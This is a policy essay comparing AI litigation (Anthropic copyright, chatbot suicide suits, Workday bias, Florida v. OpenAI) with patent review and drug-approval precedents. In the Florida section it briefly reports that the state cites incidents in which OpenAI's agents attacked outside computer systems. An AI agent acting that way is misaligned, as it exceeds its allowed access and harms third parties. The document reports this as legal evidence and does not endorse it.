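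Settlements reached after a suit begins usually leave a trace in court dockets, which list complaints as well as rulings. A run of complaints that plaintiffs drop within a few months suggests that companies are paying them. Settlements reached before anyone files are harder to find, though a regulator could ask insurers about them.

To account for arbitration, regulators can start with the company's contract. If its terms require arbitration, a lack of court cases is little evidence of whether its product causes harm. Some disputes are still visible, because California makes arbitration providers publish data on consumer cases and courts sometimes refuse to enforce arbitration clauses. Bot Mutiny reports, for example, that a federal judge kept a dispute over subscription renewals for xAI's Grok chatbot in court because the sign-up page had not shown the terms conspicuously enough.

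If people have no legal claim, the few who sue will lose early, before the court looks at what the AI system did. In *Force v. Facebook*, victims of terrorist attacks argued that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to the attackers. An appeals court held that Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, barred the claims, so the court never decided whether the algorithm had done any harm. A regulator can also compare places with different laws. If people sue over the same software only where a statute gives individuals a claim, as Illinois does for facial scans, the lack of suits elsewhere is probably due to the lack of such a law.

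### Four disputes and the six questions

The study's totals can't show which of the six questions decided a particular case. The table applies those questions to four disputes as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| | Authors v. Anthropic | Families v. chatbot companies | Job applicants v. Workday | Florida v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone notice? | Yes | Usually, if they find the conversations | Not without data on many applicants | Yes, once incidents become public |
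| Is the stake large enough? | For most, only if they sue together | Yes | For most, only if they sue together | The state needs no stake of its own |
| Is there a legal right? | Yes, against piracy | Disputed | Yes, so far | Yes, against deception |
| Can they prove the cause? | Yes, from company records | Sometimes | Not yet | More easily for deception than for injuries |
| Can the defendant pay? | Yes | The large companies can | Probably | Probably |
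| Is it in time? | Mostly, since money can repair the loss | No, except for later users | Mostly, since money can replace lost wages | Only for later users |

### Authors against Anthropic

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is about as favourable to challenge by affected parties as any AI case so far. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books to train its Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online libraries. Authors could check whether they were affected because journalists had made lists of the books in such libraries searchable.

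In June 2025, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, which allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He then allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Later that year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

Few authors would have fought a company like Anthropic alone for $3,000. Pooled claims and large potential damages made the case worth bringing. American copyright law lets a court award at least $750 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of what the owner lost. For 480,000 books, the total would range from $360m to $72bn. With so much at risk, settling made sense for Anthropic even though it had won on the question of training.

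It is less clear that $3,000 was the right amount. If the loss on each book was one $20 sale, Anthropic paid 150 times the harm. Shavell's rule divides the harm by the chance of liability, so $3,000 would be correct only if one infringer in 150 ever had to pay. The settlement paid authors for piracy, and an author whose book Anthropic had bought and scanned got nothing. Authors would argue that they had lost much more than a sale, since a model trained on their books may compete with them, but the judge had ruled against them on training.

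### Families of chatbot users

The family of someone who dies after long conversations with a chatbot has enough motive to sue, but the law and the evidence make suing difficult.

In October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. The companies argued that free speech protected what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the case continue. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. So the suits brought the families some compensation, but no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the deaths.

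Whether people who sue have good evidence depends a lot on luck. Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide, had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They sued in a California state court, so the case falls outside the federal study. A suit against Google over a 13-year-old's use of its Gemini chatbot has much less evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, it relies on her school's computer logs, which contain Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. The complaint accuses Google of suppressing the rest. Even a full transcript may not settle a case, because a suicide can have many causes and a court has to decide how much difference the chatbot made.

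The victims' relatives in three suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University have a harder task, because the gunman was the one using ChatGPT. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss all three, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In one suit it also said that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. A widow has replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company's conduct.

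If the courts decide in these families' cases that a developer owes nothing to strangers whom a user attacks, the threat of lawsuits will do little to make developers guard against misuse, including misuse far worse than a shooting.

These suits came too late for the people who died, but they may have helped other users. OpenAI introduced parental controls within about a month of the Raines' suit, and Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Legislators, regulators and reporters were also pressing the companies then, so it is hard to say how much the suits contributed to these changes.

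### Job applicants against Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its software had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Workday sells recruitment software to employers and did not itself turn him down for any of the jobs he applied for.

So far, rulings on the right to sue have largely favored Mobley and the other plaintiffs. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally let applicants with age discrimination claims sue together. In June 2026, she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

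Proving the claims may be harder. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions, which it said could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored or sorted the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained does not contain it. The court has yet to rule, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027, some four years after Mobley first sued.

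Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair point about individual claims, since AI may have played no part in many of these outcomes, but it is weak evidence that the software is unbiased. Suppose the software gave younger applicants a 5% chance of an interview and equally good older ones a 4% chance. Then 95% of the younger group and 96% of the older group would get no interview, and no applicant could see the difference. A statistician would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and would have to know their ages.

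Cruder discrimination is easier to catch. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, another case in the federal study, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused a tutoring company of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. An applicant had discovered this by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. Reapplying this way can reveal a fixed age cut-off, but not a one-point difference in the odds.

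Testing Workday's software before release might not have settled the question either. According to Workday, two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each employer chooses which to use and how to configure them. The effect on older applicants could therefore vary by employer. Records of real applicants' ages and outcomes would be more useful than a certificate for the software, and either an official or an applicants' lawyer could use them.

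### Florida against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under state law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous. It mentions mass shootings, suicides and children who became addicted to the chatbot. This public enforcement action came more than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than a year after the Florida State University shooting.

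The state has some advantages over a family. It doesn't have to show that it was injured itself, because the consumer protection statute lets the attorney general sue in the public interest. It can also combine harms that have little in common except the company. Its deception claim is mainly about what OpenAI told the public, which is easier to establish than the cause of a particular death. But the state has also claimed negligence and public nuisance, where causation is likely to matter more.

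The penalties could be large. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports a maximum of $10,000 per violation, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of one million users, the maximum would be $10bn, but nobody knows yet how a court would count violations.

The two sides spent much of the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved it to federal court and a federal judge sent it back in September. On 28 September, the attorney general asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case is decided. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists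 that motion as the latest event and the case as still under deliberation.

The motion covers much more than misleading advertisements. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), it would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. As evidence, the state cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked outside computer systems. It also cites OpenAI's own calls for regulation: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." In November, several nonprofits made a broader request than Florida's in a separate suit against five developers.

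If the court agreed, a suit over past harm would produce something close to official screening of future models. Someone would then have to decide which guardrails were good enough and who counted as independent. A state circuit court hearing a consumer protection case has no staff to test a frontier model.

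## Decide how much to screen when rivals can challenge later: the patent precedent

Patent law pairs a quick official check with later challenges by competitors. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. If the invention wasn't new, the patent stops competitors from doing something they could already do, and their customers may pay more. Competitors often have money, expertise and a clear legal right to object, which many victims of AI systems lack. This makes patents a good test of how far an authority can relax its own checks when capable challengers exist.

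### How an office grants a patent and how rivals attack it

A patent application describes the invention and sets out its claims, the numbered sentences that define what nobody else may make or sell. An examiner with technical training searches the prior art (earlier patents, publications and products) and decides whether the invention is new and would not have been obvious to a specialist. If the examiner objects, the applicant can argue or narrow the claims, and this may take several rounds.

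Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, estimated that American examiners spend an average of only 18 hours on each application, spread over two or three years. Competitors usually take no part in the examination. Applicants must disclose any relevant prior art they know of, but they don't have to look for it. Some of the best evidence, such as an earlier sale by another firm, isn't in any database an examiner could search.

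After the office grants a patent, rivals can challenge it in several ways. The costs in the table are rough and mostly about 20 years old.

| | European opposition | US inter partes review | US litigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone | Anyone except the patent's owner | Usually a firm that the owner has sued or threatened |
| When | Within nine months of the grant | From nine months after the grant, but no later than a year after the owner sues the challenger | When a dispute arises |
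| Who decides | Three examiners at the European Patent Office | Three judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which is part of the patent office | A judge or jury |
| Cost to each side | Often under $20,000 per stage | Typically hundreds of thousands of dollars | $0.5m to $4m |

An American court also demands stronger proof than the board does. The challenger needs "clear and convincing" evidence that the patent is invalid, while the board requires only that invalidity be more likely than not.

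### When the United States left patents to the courts

The first American patent law, passed in 1790, required the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General to examine applications on top of their other duties. In 1793 Congress replaced examination with registration. Anyone who filed the right papers and paid $30 got a patent, and the courts decided whether it was valid if someone disputed it.

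This lasted until 1836, when a Senate committee under John Ruggles of Maine reported that many patents were worthless because they conflicted with one another or covered things already in common use. Lawsuits were multiplying. Some people copied a machine on display in the patent office's model room, changed a trivial detail, patented the result and sold the rights to unsuspecting buyers. Congress responded that July with a law that provided the office with examiners and the power to refuse patents.

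The main problem was that a bad patent cost $30 to get and far more to remove. Competitors had a motive to challenge bad patents but could not keep up with the supply, and people who bought worthless rights often found out too late. The committee was arguing for its own bill, so its account may be one-sided. Still, the episode is decent evidence that even well-placed challengers need officials to do some screening first, though it is much weaker evidence about how thorough that screening should be.

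### Lemley's case for a light check

Lemley argued that the patent office should not try very hard to screen applications. Around 2000 it received about 275,000 applications a year and granted about 150,000 patents. Owners filed about 1,600 lawsuits a year, over at most 2,000 patents, and only about 100 cases reached trial. Nearly two-thirds of patents lapsed early because their owners stopped paying renewal fees. Lemley estimated that only about 5% of patents are litigated or licensed for royalties, though he was uneasy that nobody had a firm figure for licensing.

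He then asked what would happen if examiners had 36 hours for each application instead of 18. He assumed that the cost of each application, including the applicant's lawyers, would rise by half, and that the office would grant 10% fewer patents. The extra work would cost $1.52bn a year and save $262m, which is 10% of the $2.62bn annual cost of litigation and licensing. Society would spend about $200,000 on extra examination for each patent that anyone was ever going to litigate or license. Getting the few court cases right would cost less.

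The conclusion holds even under some more generous assumptions. Courts found 46% of patents invalid when they reached a final judgment on validity. If the extra hours eliminated that same share of litigation and licensing costs, they would save $1.21bn, which is still less than they would cost.

The owner of a bad patent can also demand a fee slightly below the cost of a lawsuit, and many firms will pay. Lemley estimated that at most $443m a year of these payments could be avoided, which again was too little to justify the extra hours.

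However, Lemley considered these possibilities separately. If both savings grow in proportion to the number of patents examiners stop, doubling examiners' time pays for itself once it prevents about 22% of grants. Lemley thought even 10% was optimistic. So the dispute depends heavily on how many bad patents examiners would catch with more time, which he had to guess.

### What happened when examiners had less time

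Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, found a way to estimate it. The US patent office gives examiners less time per application as it promotes them. For applications about artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the junior grade GS-7 to 23.4 hours at the senior grade GS-14. Within each technical unit, applications go to examiners more or less at random, so senior examiners should not be getting better inventions.

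The researchers collected 3.9 million applications from 2001 to 2017 and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, controlling for experience. Examiners granted more patents when they had less time, and the additional patents seem to have been worse. Among inventions whose applicants also sought protection in Europe and Japan, those approved by GS-14 examiners were about 7 percentage points less likely to succeed abroad than those approved by GS-7 examiners. Patents from GS-14 examiners also led to 78% more lawsuits.

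From these patterns, Frakes and Wasserman estimated what doubling everyone's time would do.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10%, assumed | 27%, estimated |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10%, assumed | 44%, estimated |
| Annual cost | $1.52bn, including applicants' lawyers | $660m, for the office alone |
| Annual saving | $262m | $904m |

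The $904m saving consists of $491m in federal litigation, $112m in cases before the patent board and $301m in applicants' legal fees, which fall because examiners with more time seem to need fewer rounds of argument. Without the legal fees, the saving is $603m, which is $57m less than the cost. But the total leaves out the higher prices and abandoned research that bad patents cause, and avoiding those could easily be worth more than $57m.

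Giving examiners more time therefore looks worthwhile, but by a smaller margin than the headline figures suggest. The two papers also disagree less than their titles imply. Frakes and Wasserman want examiners to have about 38 hours per application, and nobody in this debate thinks every application deserves the hundreds or thousands of hours that lawyers and experts may spend on the validity of one patent in a court case.

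In *Pharmaceutical Patents and Adversarial Examination*, Karshtedt suggested a compromise. Most applications would still get the quick check, but when a drug company seeks a further patent on a medicine it already sells, such as one on a new form of the same compound, makers of cheaper copies could argue against the application before the office decides. Lemley's argument assumes that the office can't tell in advance which patents will matter. In these cases it can, because the patent will probably be valuable and everyone knows which firms would want to stop it.

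### What European challengers found

The European Patent Office examines applications too, and then gives anyone nine months to object to a patent it grants. *Post-Grant Reviews in the U.S. Patent System* (Hall and Harhoff, 2004) reports that opponents challenged 7.9% of European patents granted from 1980 to 1995. Among challenged patents granted up to 1990, the office eventually revoked 34.7% and narrowed 32.7%. Another 27.4% survived unchanged, and the remaining cases closed without a decision.

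These results show that rivals found many errors that trained examiners had missed. They don't mean that two-thirds of all European patents were faulty, since opponents presumably chose patents they thought they could beat. Opponents also tended to pick valuable patents, where a mistake does the most damage, and they challenged independent inventors' patents less often than companies' patents. An office that can't tell which patents will matter can find out for free by seeing which ones rivals challenge.

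Opposition may also prevent lawsuits. Owners in Germany sued over about 0.9% of their European patents, compared with 1.9% for patents in the United States, which had no comparable procedure at the time. This is weak evidence, because the two legal systems differ in many other ways. Hall and Harhoff argued that examination is necessary even with good courts. They favoured reasonably thorough examination, then a cheap challenge procedure, then the courts.

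Challengers can also make deals that harm the public. If a rival is about to defeat a patent, the owner can offer it a licence, and the two firms then share a market that would otherwise be open to everyone. British trade mark owners can strike similar deals during a cooling-off period. A good remedy is the European Patent Office's rule that it may continue a case by itself after the opponent withdraws.

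Its procedure was slow, though. Examination took an average of 4.3 years, and an opposition followed by an appeal took about four more. American courts were no quicker. According to Lemley, a final ruling on a patent's validity came an average of 8.6 years after the patent was granted.

### Why rivals wait for each other

Free-riding discourages even wealthy competitors from challenging a patent. Suppose a patent earns its owner $10m a year, and that without it the owner and four rivals would each earn $1m. The owner would lose $9m a year if the patent were defeated. A rival that defeats it gains $1m a year, and the other three gain as much without paying for the case. Most of the remaining $5m goes to customers, who have no part in the case. In a 2004 article quoted in *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges called this a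 "grave imbalance of incentives".

The law gives each rival even more reason to let another challenge a patent first. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1971, an owner who has had a fair chance to defend a patent and lost generally can't enforce it against anyone else. But a failed challenge binds only the challenger and its close associates.

A patent owner's lawsuit can end the wait for a challenger, because the defendant then has its own damages to avoid. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a briefing from a group that favours stronger patents, quotes an official finding that in more than 80% of inter partes reviews the challenger is also disputing the patent in court. C4IP offers this as evidence of wasteful duplication, and it may be, but it also suggests that few firms challenge a patent before somebody uses it against them. A patent that deters newcomers without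 a lawsuit may therefore never be challenged.

### How the American office narrowed the later check

Congress created inter partes review in 2011 to give challengers a cheaper alternative to court. A full review can begin only if the challenger's petition has a reasonable likelihood of success on at least one claim. But the Patent Office's Director may refuse even a strong petition, and the office has used that power much more since early 2025.

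RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* reports that in February 2025 the acting Director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew guidance that had limited these refusals. In March Stewart took over the decisions and added new grounds for refusal, including one that protects older patents because their owners have "settled expectations". In October the next Director, John Squires, took personal control of every decision on whether to begin a review.

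The next table shows how many of the petitions decided by the office led to a review. The annual figures come from Johnson's *PTAB Statistics Through Two Months of FY 2026*, and a total comes from the technology breakdown in USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026). The American fiscal year starts in October, and the figures include a small number of post-grant reviews, a related procedure for new patents.

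| Period | Petitions that led to a review |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | 68% |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 50% |
| July to September 2025 | 20% to 27%, depending on the month |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 38% (314 of 823) |

Firms also stopped asking. Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups* reports a steep fall in petitions at the end of 2025.

The office has since relaxed its approach somewhat. A memo of 10 November, *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026), handed decisions about the strength of a petition back to the board's judges from 16 November. The Director still decides first whether to refuse a petition for other reasons. Such refusals fell from about 60% of petitions in June 2025 to 15% in September 2026, so the share that leads to a review may now be higher than 38%. Squires says that challengers have adapted to the new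 policy, though some have presumably done so by not filing.

More limits may follow. In October 2025 the office proposed a rule that would, among other things, generally refuse to review a claim that had already survived a challenge elsewhere. This would make free-riding riskier, since one badly argued case could prevent everyone else from getting the patent reviewed later. A year later the rule was still not final, according to *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026). Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* describes dozens of White House meetings with supporters and opponents.

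Supporters of the limits reasonably complain that a small company may have to pay to defend the same patent repeatedly, because defeating one challenger doesn't stop the next from trying. According to C4IP, 54% of petitions are one of several against the same patent. An authority that invites challenges needs some way to stop harassment.

But the first check has not become stricter to make up for the loss. Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls* covers a September 2026 Senate hearing where questions arose about whether the office had sacrificed quality to clear its backlog of applications. The board still finds many mistakes in the patents it reviews. According to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026), 244 petitions ended in a final decision between October 2025 and March 2026, and in 149 of them (61%) the board rejected every claim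 it ruled on.

Lemley defended quick patent examination on the assumption that somebody would look properly later. Firms can still go to court, but that costs more than a review and requires a higher standard of proof. An authority that makes later challenges harder should normally screen more carefully to compensate. The American case also shows how easily later challenges can be restricted without a matching increase in screening, because two successive officials sharply cut the number of reviews without any change to the statute.

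### The risk that no competitor will raise

The United States has never relied on rivals to catch patent applications that would be dangerous to publish, such as those that reveal how to build a weapon or break a code. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office screens new applications for material that could harm national security and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency considers publication dangerous, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who deliberately breaks the order can go to prison. Orders last up to a year, but agencies can renew them, and roughly 6,000 have been in force in recent years.

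Competitors would be no help here. The office normally keeps applications confidential for the first 18 months, so rivals don't know what is in them. Even a rival that did know would gain little from secrecy and might want to read the details. The weapon's future victims couldn't object either, and a court couldn't undo the disclosure once an enemy had read the published design.

The screen is practical because it has two stages. Staff quickly sort every application, and defence experts read only the ones staff pick out. The patent office can therefore check strictly for dangerous inventions even though it is relaxed about whether an invention is new.

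Officials can be too strict. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and withdrew it within months after public protests. Davida knew about the order and had good reason to fight it. When officials wrongly clear a dangerous application, nobody has both the knowledge and the motive to challenge the decision. Officials therefore tend to hear about the orders they shouldn't have imposed but not about the dangerous applications they missed. They have to look for those themselves, for example by rechecking a sample of the applications they cleared.

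### How far the precedent applies to AI

Lemley's argument works well for the thousands of modest AI products that few people will ever use, but badly for frontier models. Only a few companies make frontier models, and an authority can be fairly sure before release that many people will use them. Nearly all the money spent examining them would go to systems that matter, so Karshtedt's approach of concentrating on predictably important cases fits them better.

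The European procedure is worth copying for products that get only a light check. A challenge should be cheap and open to anyone, and the authority should be able to continue it if the challenger settles. The legislature should also guarantee the right to a review by statute, so that a new director can't take most of it away.

But a patent office can tolerate mistakes because it can undo most of them. When it cancels a patent, competitors can start selling the product the next day. They may never recover the lost years or the fees they paid, but the damage is mainly financial. If an AI model has already helped someone make a weapon, that person will still have the weapon after the model is withdrawn.

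Rivals also have less reason to expose dangerous AI models than to challenge patents. A firm that defeats a patent wins the right to use the invention. Exposing a dangerous ability in a competitor's model may win a developer some customers, but it also gives officials a reason to look for the same ability in the developer's own model.

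## Decide when to require proof of safety before release: the drug precedent

A bad medicine can kill people before anyone objects to it, so American law treats new drugs much more strictly than new patents. It uses approval regulation, which bars a company from releasing a product until an authority has reviewed required tests and consented. The United States adopted this system only after two disasters. Before 1938, it relied on lawsuits and on officials who could act only once a drug was on sale.

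### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a tablet and a powder. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell it as a liquid, and its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, normally used as an antifreeze (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

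Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize Massengill's product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons, but patients had drunk the rest.

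The victims' families sued, and by October 1938 they had collected more than $150,000, according to Time's *Medicine*, while the fine for mislabelling was $16,800. The damages were about half of the company's assets, which Time had put at $300,000, but only about $1,500 for each death.

The six questions therefore give a stronger case for leaving the elixir to affected parties than one might expect. People died within weeks, so doctors noticed. The families had a strong motive to sue and grounds for doing so, and the company could pay damages, at least in the amounts involved here. Massengill blamed the sulfanilamide rather than the solvent, but chemists and pathologists traced the deaths to the solvent within about two months.

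However, the lawsuits came after the patients had died, and the prospect of being sued had not made the company careful. Massengill's owner said that nobody there could have foreseen the deaths. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger, but the threat of damages does little to make a company run such checks when it doesn't suspect a problem. Patients had even less chance of detecting the poison in a raspberry-flavoured syrup.

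Congress responded in June 1938 with a law that made companies give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage*, the law changed the FDA from a policing agency that confiscated bad drugs into one that increasingly evaluated new ones. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency stepped in.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

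Thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, did worse on the six questions. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). Parents could see the injury but had no obvious reason to connect it with a pill taken months earlier. The drug harmed the embryo only between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, when some women would not yet have known they were pregnant. It had been on sale for about four years before two doctors, in Germany and Australia, independently identified it as the cause in 1961. Some distributors paid compensation after survivors sued, but no court convicted anyone.

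The American licensee applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, and the agency assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects, but she objected that the clinical evidence was thin, and reports of nerve damage in patients added to her doubts. Accounts differ on who had the burden of proof. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says Kelsey had to show that the drug was unsafe, while WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) puts the burden on the company. In practice, she could keep the drug off the market by asking for more evidence, since each request could restart the 60-day review period.

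This was a slightly awkward success for official screening, because no test had caught the birth defects. Mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys, so routine tests might well have missed the defects. The delay protected American children because it gave evidence time to accumulate in the 46 countries where the drug was on sale. A country can benefit from delay in this way only if other countries release the drug first.

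The screen also failed to keep thalidomide from nearly 20,000 American patients, to whom the company had distributed it without the FDA's knowledge. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* counts 17 American cases of birth defects. In October 1962 Congress gave the agency closer control over trials and required informed consent from most participants. It also ended automatic approval, so companies had to wait for the agency to approve their drugs.

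The 1962 amendments also required substantial evidence that a drug works. When the FDA and outside experts reviewed the drugs approved on safety alone since 1938, they found about a third of them ineffective. Patients are badly placed to challenge such drugs because whether they recover doesn't show whether the drug worked. Showing that it did nothing takes a comparison across many patients. The job applicants suing Workday have much the same problem.

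### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof moves during a drug's life. The table follows the current statute, as published by GovInfo, with typical numbers of participants.

| Stage | What happens | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | The company submits laboratory and animal results, and human trials may start 30 days later | The company must supply the data, but the agency must justify stopping the trial |
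| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy, take the drug to reveal basic toxicity and a tolerable dose | The agency, if it wants to halt the trial |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has | The agency, if it wants to halt the trial |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to a few thousand patients take part in larger comparisons | The agency, if it wants to halt the trial |
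| Approval | The agency reviews all the results | The company, since missing evidence is enough for a refusal |
| After approval | The company reports side effects and may have to run more studies | The agency, which needs grounds to withdraw the drug and must offer a hearing first |

The agency therefore has the most power just before approval. Afterwards, it can withdraw a drug without proving it dangerous if new evidence leaves the drug "not shown to be safe". But the company can keep selling the drug while the agency gathers that evidence, unless there is an imminent hazard to public health.

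Companies also lose much of their reason to cooperate once they have permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies behave fairly well because they will need the agency's approval for their next drug. A regulator should therefore require the most important evidence before approval and be a little sceptical of promises to provide it later.

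### What happens without approval: dietary supplements

Dietary supplements show what might have happened to drugs without these laws. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 confirmed that companies could sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without approval. A company must notify the FDA before using some new ingredients but doesn't need the agency's consent. The government generally has to prove that a supplement presents a significant or unreasonable risk before removing it as unsafe.

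Under this rule, the FDA took years to remove ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss. In 1997 it proposed limiting doses, but it withdrew much of the plan in 2000 after government auditors criticised the evidence. One manufacturer, Metabolife, had meanwhile been collecting complaints from customers. It had no duty to report them, and handed over more than 13,000 in 2002. The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, by which time it had linked them to about 155 deaths.

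Most of those reports could not establish that ephedra was the cause, since people who don't take it also have heart attacks and strokes. This made it hard for the agency to act and for victims to sue. Lawsuits had some effect. Several makers dropped ephedra before the ban, partly because liability insurance had become expensive. But Metabolife filed for bankruptcy in 2005 with many claims outstanding, so some victims also faced the judgment-proof problem.

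Congress has required companies to report serious injuries since 2007, which helps only after people have been hurt. In September 2013 doctors in Hawaii reported seven patients with severe hepatitis who had all used OxyElite Pro, another weight-loss supplement. Investigators eventually counted 97 cases across the country, including three liver transplants and one death. They found the link because several unusual cases turned up in a small state at about the same time, and it might have been missed if those patients had been scattered among fifty states.

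None of this shows that every supplement needs a drug trial. A 2015 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* estimated that supplements send about 23,000 Americans a year to emergency departments, far fewer than prescription drugs do. Most vitamins are fairly harmless, and trials would make many of them unaffordable. But the 1994 rule treats a vitamin and a powerful stimulant alike, and leaves the public to find out which supplements are dangerous.

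### Approving too much and approving too little

A drug agency can err by approving a harmful or useless drug, or by delaying or refusing a good one. Both mistakes can kill people, but officials tend to get more blame for the first. A child injured by thalidomide can be identified, and so can the official who approved the drug. Someone who dies because a heart drug arrived two years late looks like any other heart patient, and the family will probably never know that the delay caused the death.

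The law partly corrects for this, because a company can appeal to a federal court when the agency refuses its drug. But the company may hesitate to antagonise the agency that will judge its next product. Patients waiting for a drug cannot appeal, but they sometimes organise. In 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters for faster access to treatments. Four years later Congress let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for the agency meeting deadlines.

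In 2008, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that those faster reviews gave patients between 140,000 and 310,000 additional years of life by getting drugs to them sooner. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs that the agency approved and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is about two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss.

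This is good evidence that the FDA had been too slow, but not that it should stop screening, since the faster reviews still required the same kinds of trials. Reviews can also be too fast. Carpenter and two other researchers found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their figures.

The right standard of proof depends on the disease. A conventional trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. In 2019, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the chance that would minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had few good treatments, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the usual standard. An agency that applies one threshold to everything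 will be too cautious about some products and too lax about others.

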